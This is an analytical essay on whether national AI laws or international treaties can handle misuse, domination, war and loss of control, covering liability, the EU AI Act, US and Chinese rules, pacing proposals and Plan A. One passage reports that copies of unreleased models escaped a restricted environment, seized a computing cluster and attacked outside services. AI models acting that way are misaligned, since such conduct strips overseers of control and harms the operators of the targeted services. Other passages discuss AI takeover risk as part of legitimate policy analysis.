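Other defences can look like preparations for an attack. A missile shield protects the country that owns it but weakens its rival's nuclear deterrent. Bug-finding raises a milder form of the same problem. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program" because chosen defenders get the model first. Anthropic has said it wants to extend the programme with help from the US and allied governments. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder who will see the flaws in software that China also uses, and whether those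 people will report them all. Sharing the findings with Chinese companies would reduce this fear, but defences don't stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI.

Stronger defences offer even less protection from a state that has already pulled far ahead. Buterin says defence becomes unrealistic when one actor has a long lead. A much better AI could look for weaknesses that the defenders' models cannot detect, and the leading state might not need to attack if it could dominate trade and industry. Encryption can help dissidents hide from their own government, but the government can ban encryption or arrest the dissidents.

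Buterin proposes spreading AI widely enough that nobody gets a long lead, although he would not speed up development of the most capable systems merely because they were open source. Spreading AI would give weaker countries a better chance of defending themselves, but it would also leave society less time to adapt before criminals got the same abilities.

For someone who fears the leading state, the buffer is the dangerous period, because the leader then has an ability that others lack. If developers waited longer to publish their models, hospitals would have more time to prepare for criminals, but the leading state would also have sole use of the best systems for longer.

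## Whether national regulation would be enough

A country doesn't need any other country's permission to fund air filters or to make a power company pay for damage hackers cause through its computers. Many people who expect AI to obey its users think ordinary legislation can deal with the rest of the danger too.

### The argument for national law

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems do what people tell them to do.
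2. So when an AI system causes harm, some person either intended it or was careless.
3. Every person is subject to the law of some country.
4. That law can deter or stop them, through liability, licensing and criminal penalties.
5. So countries do not need a treaty.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. This is evidence against the claim that AI does as it is told, but an optimist can treat it as a fault that developers will learn to fix. The rest of the argument is worth examining on that assumption.

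Courts already divide blame between several careless people, so they could probably do the same for a user, a developer and a hosting company. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies and opposes a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). An advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, because developers, who know their models best, make that judgment and pay damages if they get it wrong.

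However, liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the bill would be $10 trillion. A bill a tenth of that size would already bankrupt the company, so the larger one does not make it any more careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting regulation in addition to liability, and agrees that liability alone is not enough. Licensing or compulsory testing can fill this gap, and a country can introduce either by itself.

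The argument fails at its fourth step when the people involved are in different countries, even if each is subject to some country's law. Suppose a gang in Russia downloads a Chinese company's open-weight model and uses it to shut down a hospital in Germany. German prosecutors can charge the gang, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. Russia could prosecute them but has little reason to, since no Russian was hurt. A German court could order the Chinese company to pay, but would struggle to collect if the company has no assets in Europe. China could act against the company, but it also has little reason to.

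National regulation fails more completely when the user of the AI is a government. An army that uses obedient AI to overpower a neighbouring country is usually acting legally under its own country's laws, and the neighbour's courts cannot stop it.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a rule costs a country 40 and prevents harm of 100 worldwide, 25 of it in that country. Adopting the rule leaves the country 15 worse off and the rest of the world 75 better off. A government that counts only its own citizens will not adopt it, though the world as a whole would gain 60.

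If *H* is the harm the rule prevents worldwide, *s* the share that would fall at home and *C* the cost, the government adopts the rule alone only if

*s* × *H* > *C*.

If the harm is 100 and the cost is 40, more than 40% of the harm has to fall at home. The table keeps the cost at 40 and changes the other numbers to resemble different kinds of harm. All the figures are invented.

| Danger the rule addresses | Harm prevented worldwide | Harm prevented at home | Result of adopting it alone |
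|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, with most victims abroad | 100 | 25 | Country loses 15 |
| Bad medical advice from a chatbot, with most users at home | 100 | 60 | Country gains 20 |
| Help with starting an epidemic, when no foreign model is as capable | 2,000 | 100 | Country gains 60 |
| The same help, when foreign models are as capable | 200 | 10 | Country loses 30 |

National law suits the medical chatbot well, as it does AI that harms children or discriminates against job applicants, because the victims vote in the country that makes the rules.

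Only 5% of the harm from the epidemic falls at home, but the total is so large that even a selfish government would regulate its own developers. In the last row, the rule fails because terrorists who can't use the domestic model switch to a foreign one nine times out of ten, so acting alone no longer achieves much. Some cyberattacks already resemble this case, because open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

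If superintelligence let the United States dictate terms to every other country, the harm would fall abroad and some Americans might gain. A selfish American government would therefore have no reason to outlaw such domination, even if the law had no other downside. Most victims of a coup would be in the country where it happened, so national law is the right tool against coups as long as the plotters don't already control it. War hurts both rivals, but restraint by one prevents it only if the other responds.

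### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and order it to withdraw a model. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

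These duties apply wherever the developer is based, so the Chinese company in the hospital example would have to assess the risk of cyberattacks if it offered its model in Europe. But the Russian gang could download a copy elsewhere. The Act also exempts AI for purely military or national security purposes. Its code of practice lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks for developers to consider. Most of these concern misuse, and the list leaves out the danger that one state will use AI to dominate others.

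New European rules on product liability start on 9 December 2026, as Constantin noted. Under them, people injured by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless, but they will still have to show that the software was defective. That is hard to show when a model did what a criminal asked.

The United States still has no general federal law on frontier models. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government reviews some of them before release, but the process is voluntary and confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to at least publish the framework for these reviews. On 29 September, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks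 after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

A US Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state laws. A House draft from June would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

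Those state laws are the main binding American rules on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups both laws with SB 315, a transparency measure in Illinois.

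The US government can already act quickly against a single company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A country's laws can therefore affect users all over the world if the company is based there. This may not reassure foreigners, since the same power lets the US government deny a hospital in Brazil a model it depends on.

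China regulates AI through a series of narrower rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow strict rules on content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Rules from September 2025 require labels on AI-generated material. A voluntary government framework from the same month discusses weapons and loss of control. The 2023 rules do not cover AI that companies develop without offering it to the public in China, and they were not written to stop a company from publishing model weights that foreigners will download.

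### Acting first at home

Amodei has proposed the most prominent plan for American legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) names five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training runs or releases. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

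Amodei's position is far milder than the MIRI agreement. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He would coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

The bar for blocking a model might be high. An earlier Anthropic draft, from October, set it at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California defines a catastrophe in much the same way. Such a test could block a model that helps terrorists but might easily allow one that faithfully helps a president spy on opponents. Congress would also have to decide whether deaths abroad count, as in the example above.

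Sacks calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and embedded evaluators, especially if they sell only one family of models. Sacks says the system would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use. He had already objected to the October draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he expects to cover much of Silicon Valley eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

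He has a point about the number. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed needs about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 operations in the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training, or half as long in 8-bit arithmetic. If renting one costs $2.50 an hour, the final training run costs about $14 million in 16-bit or $7 million in 8-bit, which a well-funded start-up can afford even if failed runs and salaries multiply the bill. But legislators can deal with this without giving up on regulation. California exempts smaller companies from most duties by adding a revenue test. European guidelines generally treat a business that customises someone else's model as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few businesses use nearly that much.

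A revenue test could exempt a small company that publishes a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. To prevent misuse, it would make more sense to exempt companies whose models lack dangerous abilities than companies with little revenue. Sacks is right to be suspicious when a company drafts its own rules, though the 60- to 90-day wait would probably burden the leading developers most.

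The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further than Amodei. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, from the easiest to carry out to the hardest:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models. For instance, the government could make them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. This leaves 5% for making models more capable.
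- Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, for example 1% a month.

The group would normally take these options in order but use only one of the middle two. In principle it prefers the limit on risk, since that rewards a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. Publishing safety research is meant to spare officials from judging what counts as safety, because a company that disguised other work as safety research would be spending money to help its competitors.

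The 1% figure is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a disaster would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group acknowledges this and compares the figure with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It chose 1% to illustrate what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

If AI reliably obeys, assessors of AI takeover risk would find almost none, so the limit would rarely apply. The nine-month rule would still be useful to someone worried about domination, because the public would often get a model before its developer could use it to build a better one, making it harder for a company to pull far ahead in secret. The AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could abuse subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a fixed share of computing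 power applies to every company equally. Amodei's proposed power to block training carries the same danger, since a president could use it to threaten a developer that refused to build him an obedient army.

The usual objection to this is that China would win the AI race. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on those grounds in September and said companies had a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The AI Futures Project replies that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models. The United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. A slowdown might lengthen the lead if companies used the time to protect their models from spies.

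That reply depends on an uncertain estimate, and some measures put the best Chinese open models only about three months behind. It is also more persuasive to pessimists. In the group's example, a year of careful use cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, enough to justify losing a great deal of advantage. An optimist sees no such gain, so would need to use the year for something else, such as securing hospitals or passing laws against coups.

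An American law would do little to reassure the Chinese government, because Chinese officials could not check whether OpenAI was using 70% of its chips to serve customers, and Congress could repeal the law at any time. The AI Futures Project expects domestic limits to provide about a year of extra time at most, whereas an international agreement might provide years or even decades.

IFP prefers to prepare now and restrict later. In July, AI company employees called for ways to pace automated research. IFP then proposed that officials identify in advance which kinds of that research would be dangerous, and at what level. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or improving safety. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

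Most of its 23 recommendations concern preparation. They include legal protection for whistleblowers, a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which tests models for the US government. IFP chose measures that would be hard for officials to abuse and would help even if automated research turned out to be harmless, so an optimist can support most of them. They would not prevent a war or a foreign takeover by themselves, but a working method of verification would make it easier to reach an agreement that might.

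### Between national law and a global treaty

Countries can cooperate without a binding global regime by accepting each other's tests, an arrangement called mutual recognition. American and European regulators already do this for much of aircraft certification, and Amodei has proposed aviation as a model for testing AI. If recognition halved a country's cost for the rule in the example to 20, the country would adopt the rule, because it would prevent harm of 25 at home. But mutual recognition requires trust, and after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, European regulators insisted on reviewing the design themselves. Mutual recognition could help against misuse, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's certificates for systems that might decide a war.

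Shared standards are a less demanding option. CAISI and its British counterpart have already tested a Chinese model together. IFP wants national AI institutes to agree on how to manage automated research, and it wants the US to use its dialogue with China to write guidelines and prepare ways to check that they are followed. Common tests make it easier for countries to compare safeguards against misuse. They might also reduce the fear of war a little, since each government would have a better idea of what the other can build. But a government that expects its rival to seek supremacy will not rely on guidelines.

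Conditions on market access can change how foreign developers behave, as those in the EU's AI Act do. A developer will comply if it earns more in Europe than compliance costs. Some of the benefit reaches other countries, because the developer has to test the model only once and people everywhere can read the results. However, the developer can switch off some safeguards for customers elsewhere. The threat of exclusion from the market also has little effect on a developer with no European sales, and a government that hopes for a decisive military advantage will not give it up so that its companies can sell AI in Europe. Conditions on market access are therefore mainly useful against misuse.

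Small coalitions can do more. Suppose each of four identical countries can pay 40 for a rule that prevents harm of 25 in each country.

| Countries that adopt the rule | Result for each that adopts it | Result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 35 | 75 |
| 4 | 60 | – |

Two countries already gain by acting together, provided each would stop if the other did. A third would rather stay outside, where it gets 50 without acting, than join and get 35. The pair could persuade it to join by restricting trade with outsiders, if the restrictions made the third country worse off by more than 15. The same restrictions would also bring in the fourth country.

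National regulation works when each country's rules prevent a separate part of the harm. It does not work if one country can undo everyone else's efforts, for instance by letting its companies publish a model that helps people make pathogens. A treaty then has to include every country whose developers could build such a model. For now that mostly means the United States and China, so a treaty to delay the release of dangerous weights could start with very few members but would need both of them.

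The United States and China are also the essential members of a treaty meant to prevent war, because an agreement between them could limit the gap in AI capability that each fears. Russia would be a likely third member. A coalition of American allies would widen that gap if it pooled its members' chips to get further ahead of China.

Countries that fear domination by either power need a different group of countries. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have few of the strongest models, but the leading AI projects depend on their machines, materials and chips. Together they could demand inspections or a share of control in exchange for continued supply. Taiwan, which relies on American protection, would find it hard to threaten to cut off supply.

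## Limits on automated AI research, and when each rationale would lift them

A treaty that capped every large training run would also block harmless models. A limit on AI that does AI research is narrower, and it has the strongest case of any development limit for helping with misuse, domination, war and loss of control all at once.

MacAskill argued for limiting automated AI research in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (January 2026). He expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all the work of AI research. Developers could then go quickly from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence, which might be very hard to control. Governments would have very little time to deal with many new technologies, and a small lead in AI could become a decisive advantage over everyone else.

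If AI is obedient, only the problem of control goes away. A country six months behind would still have good reason to panic, and engineers who need nine months to secure water companies might face several new kinds of attack before they finished. Misuse is the weakest reason to limit automated research, because terrorists could do a lot of harm with AI that improves at an ordinary pace.

### MacAskill's selective limit

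Most plans for an international AI project, including MacAskill's own, reserve all training above a compute threshold for the project. MacAskill now suggests reserving training above the threshold only if the AI is meant to meaningfully automate machine-learning research, engineering or chip design, or to produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

| Training run | Above the threshold? | Dangerous aim? | Reserved for the project? |
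|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for cancer screening | Yes | No | No |
| Large model to replace AI researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small model that finds better training methods | No | Yes | No |
| Small model that helps make a pathogen | No | Yes | No |

The last row is a problem for anyone worried about misuse. As training gets cheaper, more of the models that can help make a pathogen will fall below the threshold, where the rule does not apply.

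MacAskill describes two ways to enforce the rule. Companies could need permission for every run above the threshold, which they would get if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Or the law could forbid large models that meaningfully improve that automation and require no permission for anything else. He considers the permission system more restrictive but less risky.

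Either way, only a handful of companies could afford such large runs, so inspectors could watch them closely. Inspectors could test a model at regular intervals during training, and some could work inside the company. MacAskill thinks companies would have little reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from other AI, while a company caught cheating might lose the right to train models and its managers might go to prison.

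He also wants governments to pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for instance by forecasting, advising on policy or finding agreements that benefit both sides. Countries outside the project could use these systems too, which would give them less reason to race.

Who may do the reserved work matters a great deal for the stability rationale. In MacAskill's earlier plan, the United States has a majority of the votes and China is not a founder. China would then see a rule that stops Chinese companies from automating AI research while an American-led project carries on. A ban that applied to everyone would do more to prevent a war.

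### Where to draw the line

One reader of MacAskill's proposal doubted that anyone could draw a bright line around AI that "meaningfully" does AI research. MacAskill replied that fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a court usually deals with fraud afterward, when there are victims and documents to examine and it can order the culprit to pay the money back. It could not reverse a sudden acceleration in AI. But managers who risk prison tend to stay well away from a vague boundary, so the rule might be stricter in practice than on paper.

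AI research consists largely of programming, so a ban on meaningful automation, read literally, could cover the coding assistants that programmers everywhere already use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A treaty could instead limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

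1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

The table assumes that AI works 100 times as fast as people. It leaves out chip shortages and delays from experiments, so real speed-ups would be smaller.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

AI can therefore do half the work without much danger, and a treaty that set the limit at a fourfold speed-up would not restrict today's coding assistants. But automating the last tenth of the work makes research about 11 times faster than it was with nine tenths automated, and a company might take that step within months. Inspectors would therefore have to measure often and know what a company's AI systems were doing throughout the day. In practice, the limit is a rule on how companies use AI, and inspectors have a better chance of checking that at a few very large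 companies than anywhere else.

MacAskill admits that others might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by training it further. If the original took 10^27 FLOP, another 10^24 FLOP of training on research tasks would add only 0.1%. The rule would have to count the original training too, and nobody could enforce the rule once the weights were public. A limit on automated research therefore needs a rule against publishing the weights of the largest models.

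In a companion proposal, Forethought suggests that a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks and economic indicators, decide when an "intelligence explosion" has begun, meaning a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress. Once the panel declares that it has, the United States would pause frontier development for a month. Governments would use that time to negotiate treaties on AI and on related problems, such as how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

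Experts can respond to things a benchmark misses, but they can also be wrong, and one reader worried that they might declare an intelligence explosion that was not happening. A one-month pause is short enough for the United States to keep its lead, which makes it easier to win support in Washington. But China would get little from the pause unless the negotiations produced something longer.

### Plan A

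The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, is a much longer treaty proposal written with several dangers in mind. It tells the story of a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains its steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also track down existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The group thinks they could find about 98.5% of existing chips. Private companies continue to train models in these data centres, under a ceiling on ability that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at AI that matches top human experts and use it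 to work on alignment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, set out the principles behind the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said developers should slow down, publish nearly everything about how they train models, and let companies in other countries catch up. If the deal breaks down, he added, governments should destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody can race faster than they could have before.

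| Feature | Main danger it addresses | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress under a shared ceiling | Loss of control and war | Researchers have more time, and neither country suddenly pulls ahead |
| Open research | Domination | The public can see what values companies train into AI, and rivals can copy their methods |
| Many companies in many countries | Domination | No government or chief executive has a monopoly |
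| No open weights for advanced models | Misuse | Terrorists cannot download a model and remove its safeguards |
| Data centres that the other side can destroy | War | Breaking the deal brings less advantage |

These features sometimes work against each other. Open research makes it harder for a company to hide a secret loyalty in its AI, but it also gives everyone better training methods. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), from the team that wrote the plan, replies that removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computation than training a new one from published methods. That is true, but training a new one takes less computation every year. When a reader objected that open research might produce superintelligence that runs on modest hardware, AI Futures Project pointed out that the plan also tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms.

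Plan A can't last forever. Alexander notes that arms control treaties tend to collapse, and that training will eventually need so little hardware that people could build dangerous AI undetected. Some chips will also stay hidden. If the world has about 20 million leading AI chips, the missing 1.5% is 300,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four days at half speed. The group estimates that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A must therefore achieve its aims within a decade or two, whether or not the fears that led people to support it have gone away by then.

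Kokotajlo is not very hopeful about Plan A. The authors put the chance of governments adopting something like it at 5–20%, and he thinks that even if governments did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Critics of Plan A

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, dislikes the idea of a grand plan. He thinks societies should keep learning by trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as biological attacks. His most serious objection is that Plan A would give governments tools for repression. Taps on data-centre networks and the power to shut down most training would help an authoritarian ruler. He argues that the plan's inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal, not governments that abuse it.

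The authors answer that governments already have most of this power. An American president can use emergency laws to take over a company's work, or block its models with export controls. The taps would let foreign governments and the public see what Washington can already see. The authors also deny wanting to nationalise AI companies or create a central planner, and say their plan would put more companies and countries at the frontier.

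This reply is more convincing about the United States than about China. Chinese citizens would learn from published training code how a model works, but they would have no independent courts or elections to use against a government that misused it. In the discussion below the reply, one author conceded that Plan A involves governments more than the present system does, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly. Krier, who strongly opposes the plan, still accepts precautions against biological misuse, but he wants to keep them separate from a general limit on AI.

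The authors found the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn's criticism more constructive. 1a3orn points out that Plan A explains in detail how two governments could watch each other and destroy each other's chips, but barely explains how they would settle a disagreement. Suppose American regulators approve a new training method that Chinese regulators consider dangerous. The two governments can bargain or make threats, but they have no agreed procedure for settling the dispute. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes open research as the regime's main way of deciding its rules. Shared evidence would help when the dispute is about facts, but much less when each side wants a rule that favours its own companies.

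1a3orn adds that a government might destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on them than America's did, China could gain by destroying both countries' data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that the team would welcome a better structure, and that even a loose deal would be much better than the present race. The second point may be right, but someone whose main fear is war should also compare the deal with measures such as hotlines and notice of training runs, which don't require either country to make its economy vulnerable to the other.

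Privacy is another problem, since inspectors could read much of what people ask AI to do. The author replied that Plan A could still work with far more private use and without its ban on open weights. Dropping the ban would please people who fear surveillance, but it would remove the plan's main protection against misuse.

### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson of Forethought supports the basic idea of Plan A but worries about what happens if it fails. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the chips that countries accumulate during the slowdown to firewood piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of *C*, the speed-up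 is therefore

5^(log₁₀ *C*).

This comes to 25 times in 2033 and about 600 times in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. A commenter on the forum version, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, reasonably doubts such extreme figures. More chips won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to run. But even a month would give a rival alarmingly little time to respond.

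The plan would make it easy for each side to destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and would stop working without regular coded messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under similar American control. Davidson doubts that a government could detect cheating and act on it within days, and he is even less sure that it would want to act.

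Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to hit back. Under the plan, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy Chinese ones. On the plan's figures for 2040, this exchange would reduce China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth of it, because each country also keeps a reserve of chips that reflects its position before the deal. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

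Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to get rid of data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that better algorithms leak more easily to secret projects, and that developers may find it harder to follow the reasoning of AI that relies on those algorithms. He also worries that Plan A would help China catch up, which could end in a global dictatorship if the deal then failed. A Chinese official would have the opposite worry about a version that kept China behind.

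How much the dry tinder matters depends on what people expect without the deal. Davidson notes that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if it happens faster, while someone who puts the risk at 10% has much more to lose. He also argues that governments would carry out the threat of destruction only if they still believed a fast explosion would probably end in an AI takeover. If they came to believe that AI would obey them, the threat would become much less credible just as a race became more attractive.

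### What the employees agreed on

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The letter warns that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

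The signatories wanted government help because each company feared falling behind its competitors if it slowed down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed a need to slow down.

The employees had different reasons for signing, and Mowshowitz (2026) collected some of them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Among the signatories from OpenAI, Leo Gao compared automated research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, Micah Carroll was worried about misuse as well as misalignment, and Jason Wolfe wanted the public to have a democratic say in how fast companies go. Another opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

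The letter says that society may need time to "address emerging risks". MIRI's Nate Soares complained that readers would think of today's security failures, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it should be, because a more precise letter would have had fewer signatures.

Buterin suggests a similar approach to a slowdown itself in a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also by Mowshowitz. He proposes that people agree in advance on alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a pause. People who expect these events would accept the deal because they want the pause, while sceptics would accept it because they don't expect the pause to happen. This is a clever way to begin an agreement among people with different beliefs, but it doesn't specify when the agreement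 should end.

### Agreeing on the reason

A good condition for relaxing a limit has to track the danger that led to it, so governments have to agree on why they want the limit as well as on the limit itself. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects this to be difficult, because some governments may worry about rogue AI and others about failing nuclear deterrents, engineered pandemics or unemployment.

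Older treaties offer little guidance on when to lift limits. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that defined success and ended once countries achieved it. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for example, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and Washington was more worried about terrorists and smaller hostile states. Its reason for accepting the limit had gone, although Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

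Someone who fears losing control of AI would lift the limits on automated AI research once researchers had solved alignment. Someone worried about misuse would wait for defences, such as secure hospitals and working DNA screening. Someone who fears domination would wait until no government or company could use AI to overpower the rest, either because several had comparable systems or because they could stop one another. Someone worried about war would first need to know that neither rival could gain a decisive lead before the other could respond.

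Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips, but there is no agreed test for whether alignment works, and people can manipulate the evidence. Finke suggests that a period without AI incidents might be weak evidence of safety, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the treaty could cause an incident. Companies that wanted to end the treaty would do whatever satisfied the wording of its conditions, even if the danger remained.

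Finke quotes the MIRI team's suggested conditions for ending its halt: an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also mentions a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in".

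The MIRI list covers more than alignment, which makes it easier for different governments to accept. It also makes the halt longer, since the halt ends only when the last condition is met. If each of the three conditions had an independent 60% chance of being met within ten years, the chance of all three being met by then would be only 22%. Finke thinks a global project might be particularly unlikely, because few governments would want to create an organisation powerful enough to rival them. A monitored project would also leave some people who fear domination unsatisfied, unless they knew whose orders its AI would follow.

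Finke recommends a five-year agreement instead. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre in less time, so members would have time to react if an outsider started to catch up.

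Finke's treaty expires unless its members agree to extend it, so a country that wants it to end can refuse. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and either the United States or China can keep its limits in place by blocking a decision to relax them.

### Alignment solved in year three

Suppose four countries sign a treaty in 2030 that limits automated research and large training runs, and makes developers wait before publishing model weights. In 2033 an expert panel announces that developers can now make any AI system reliably do what its operator intends. Suppose also that the panel is right, though some pessimists would doubt it. Soares, for example, expects that people who use AI to help solve alignment will probably settle on wrong answers.

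The table gives each country one main reason for signing. Real governments would have several.

| Country and its reason for signing | Limits on research and training | Delay in publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States, loss of control | Lift now | Lift now |
| Germany, misuse | Lift now | Keep until hospitals and water companies are secure |
| China, an American breakout that could lead to war | Keep until neither side could suddenly pull ahead | No strong view |
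| Brazil, domination by either power | Keep until other countries have a share of control | Lift now, to spread AI more widely |

Germany and Brazil now disagree about open weights, although both may have voted for the same treaty three years earlier. The split between the United States and China is more dangerous. An American AI system that might have turned on its makers threatened both countries, but one that reliably follows American orders mainly threatens China.

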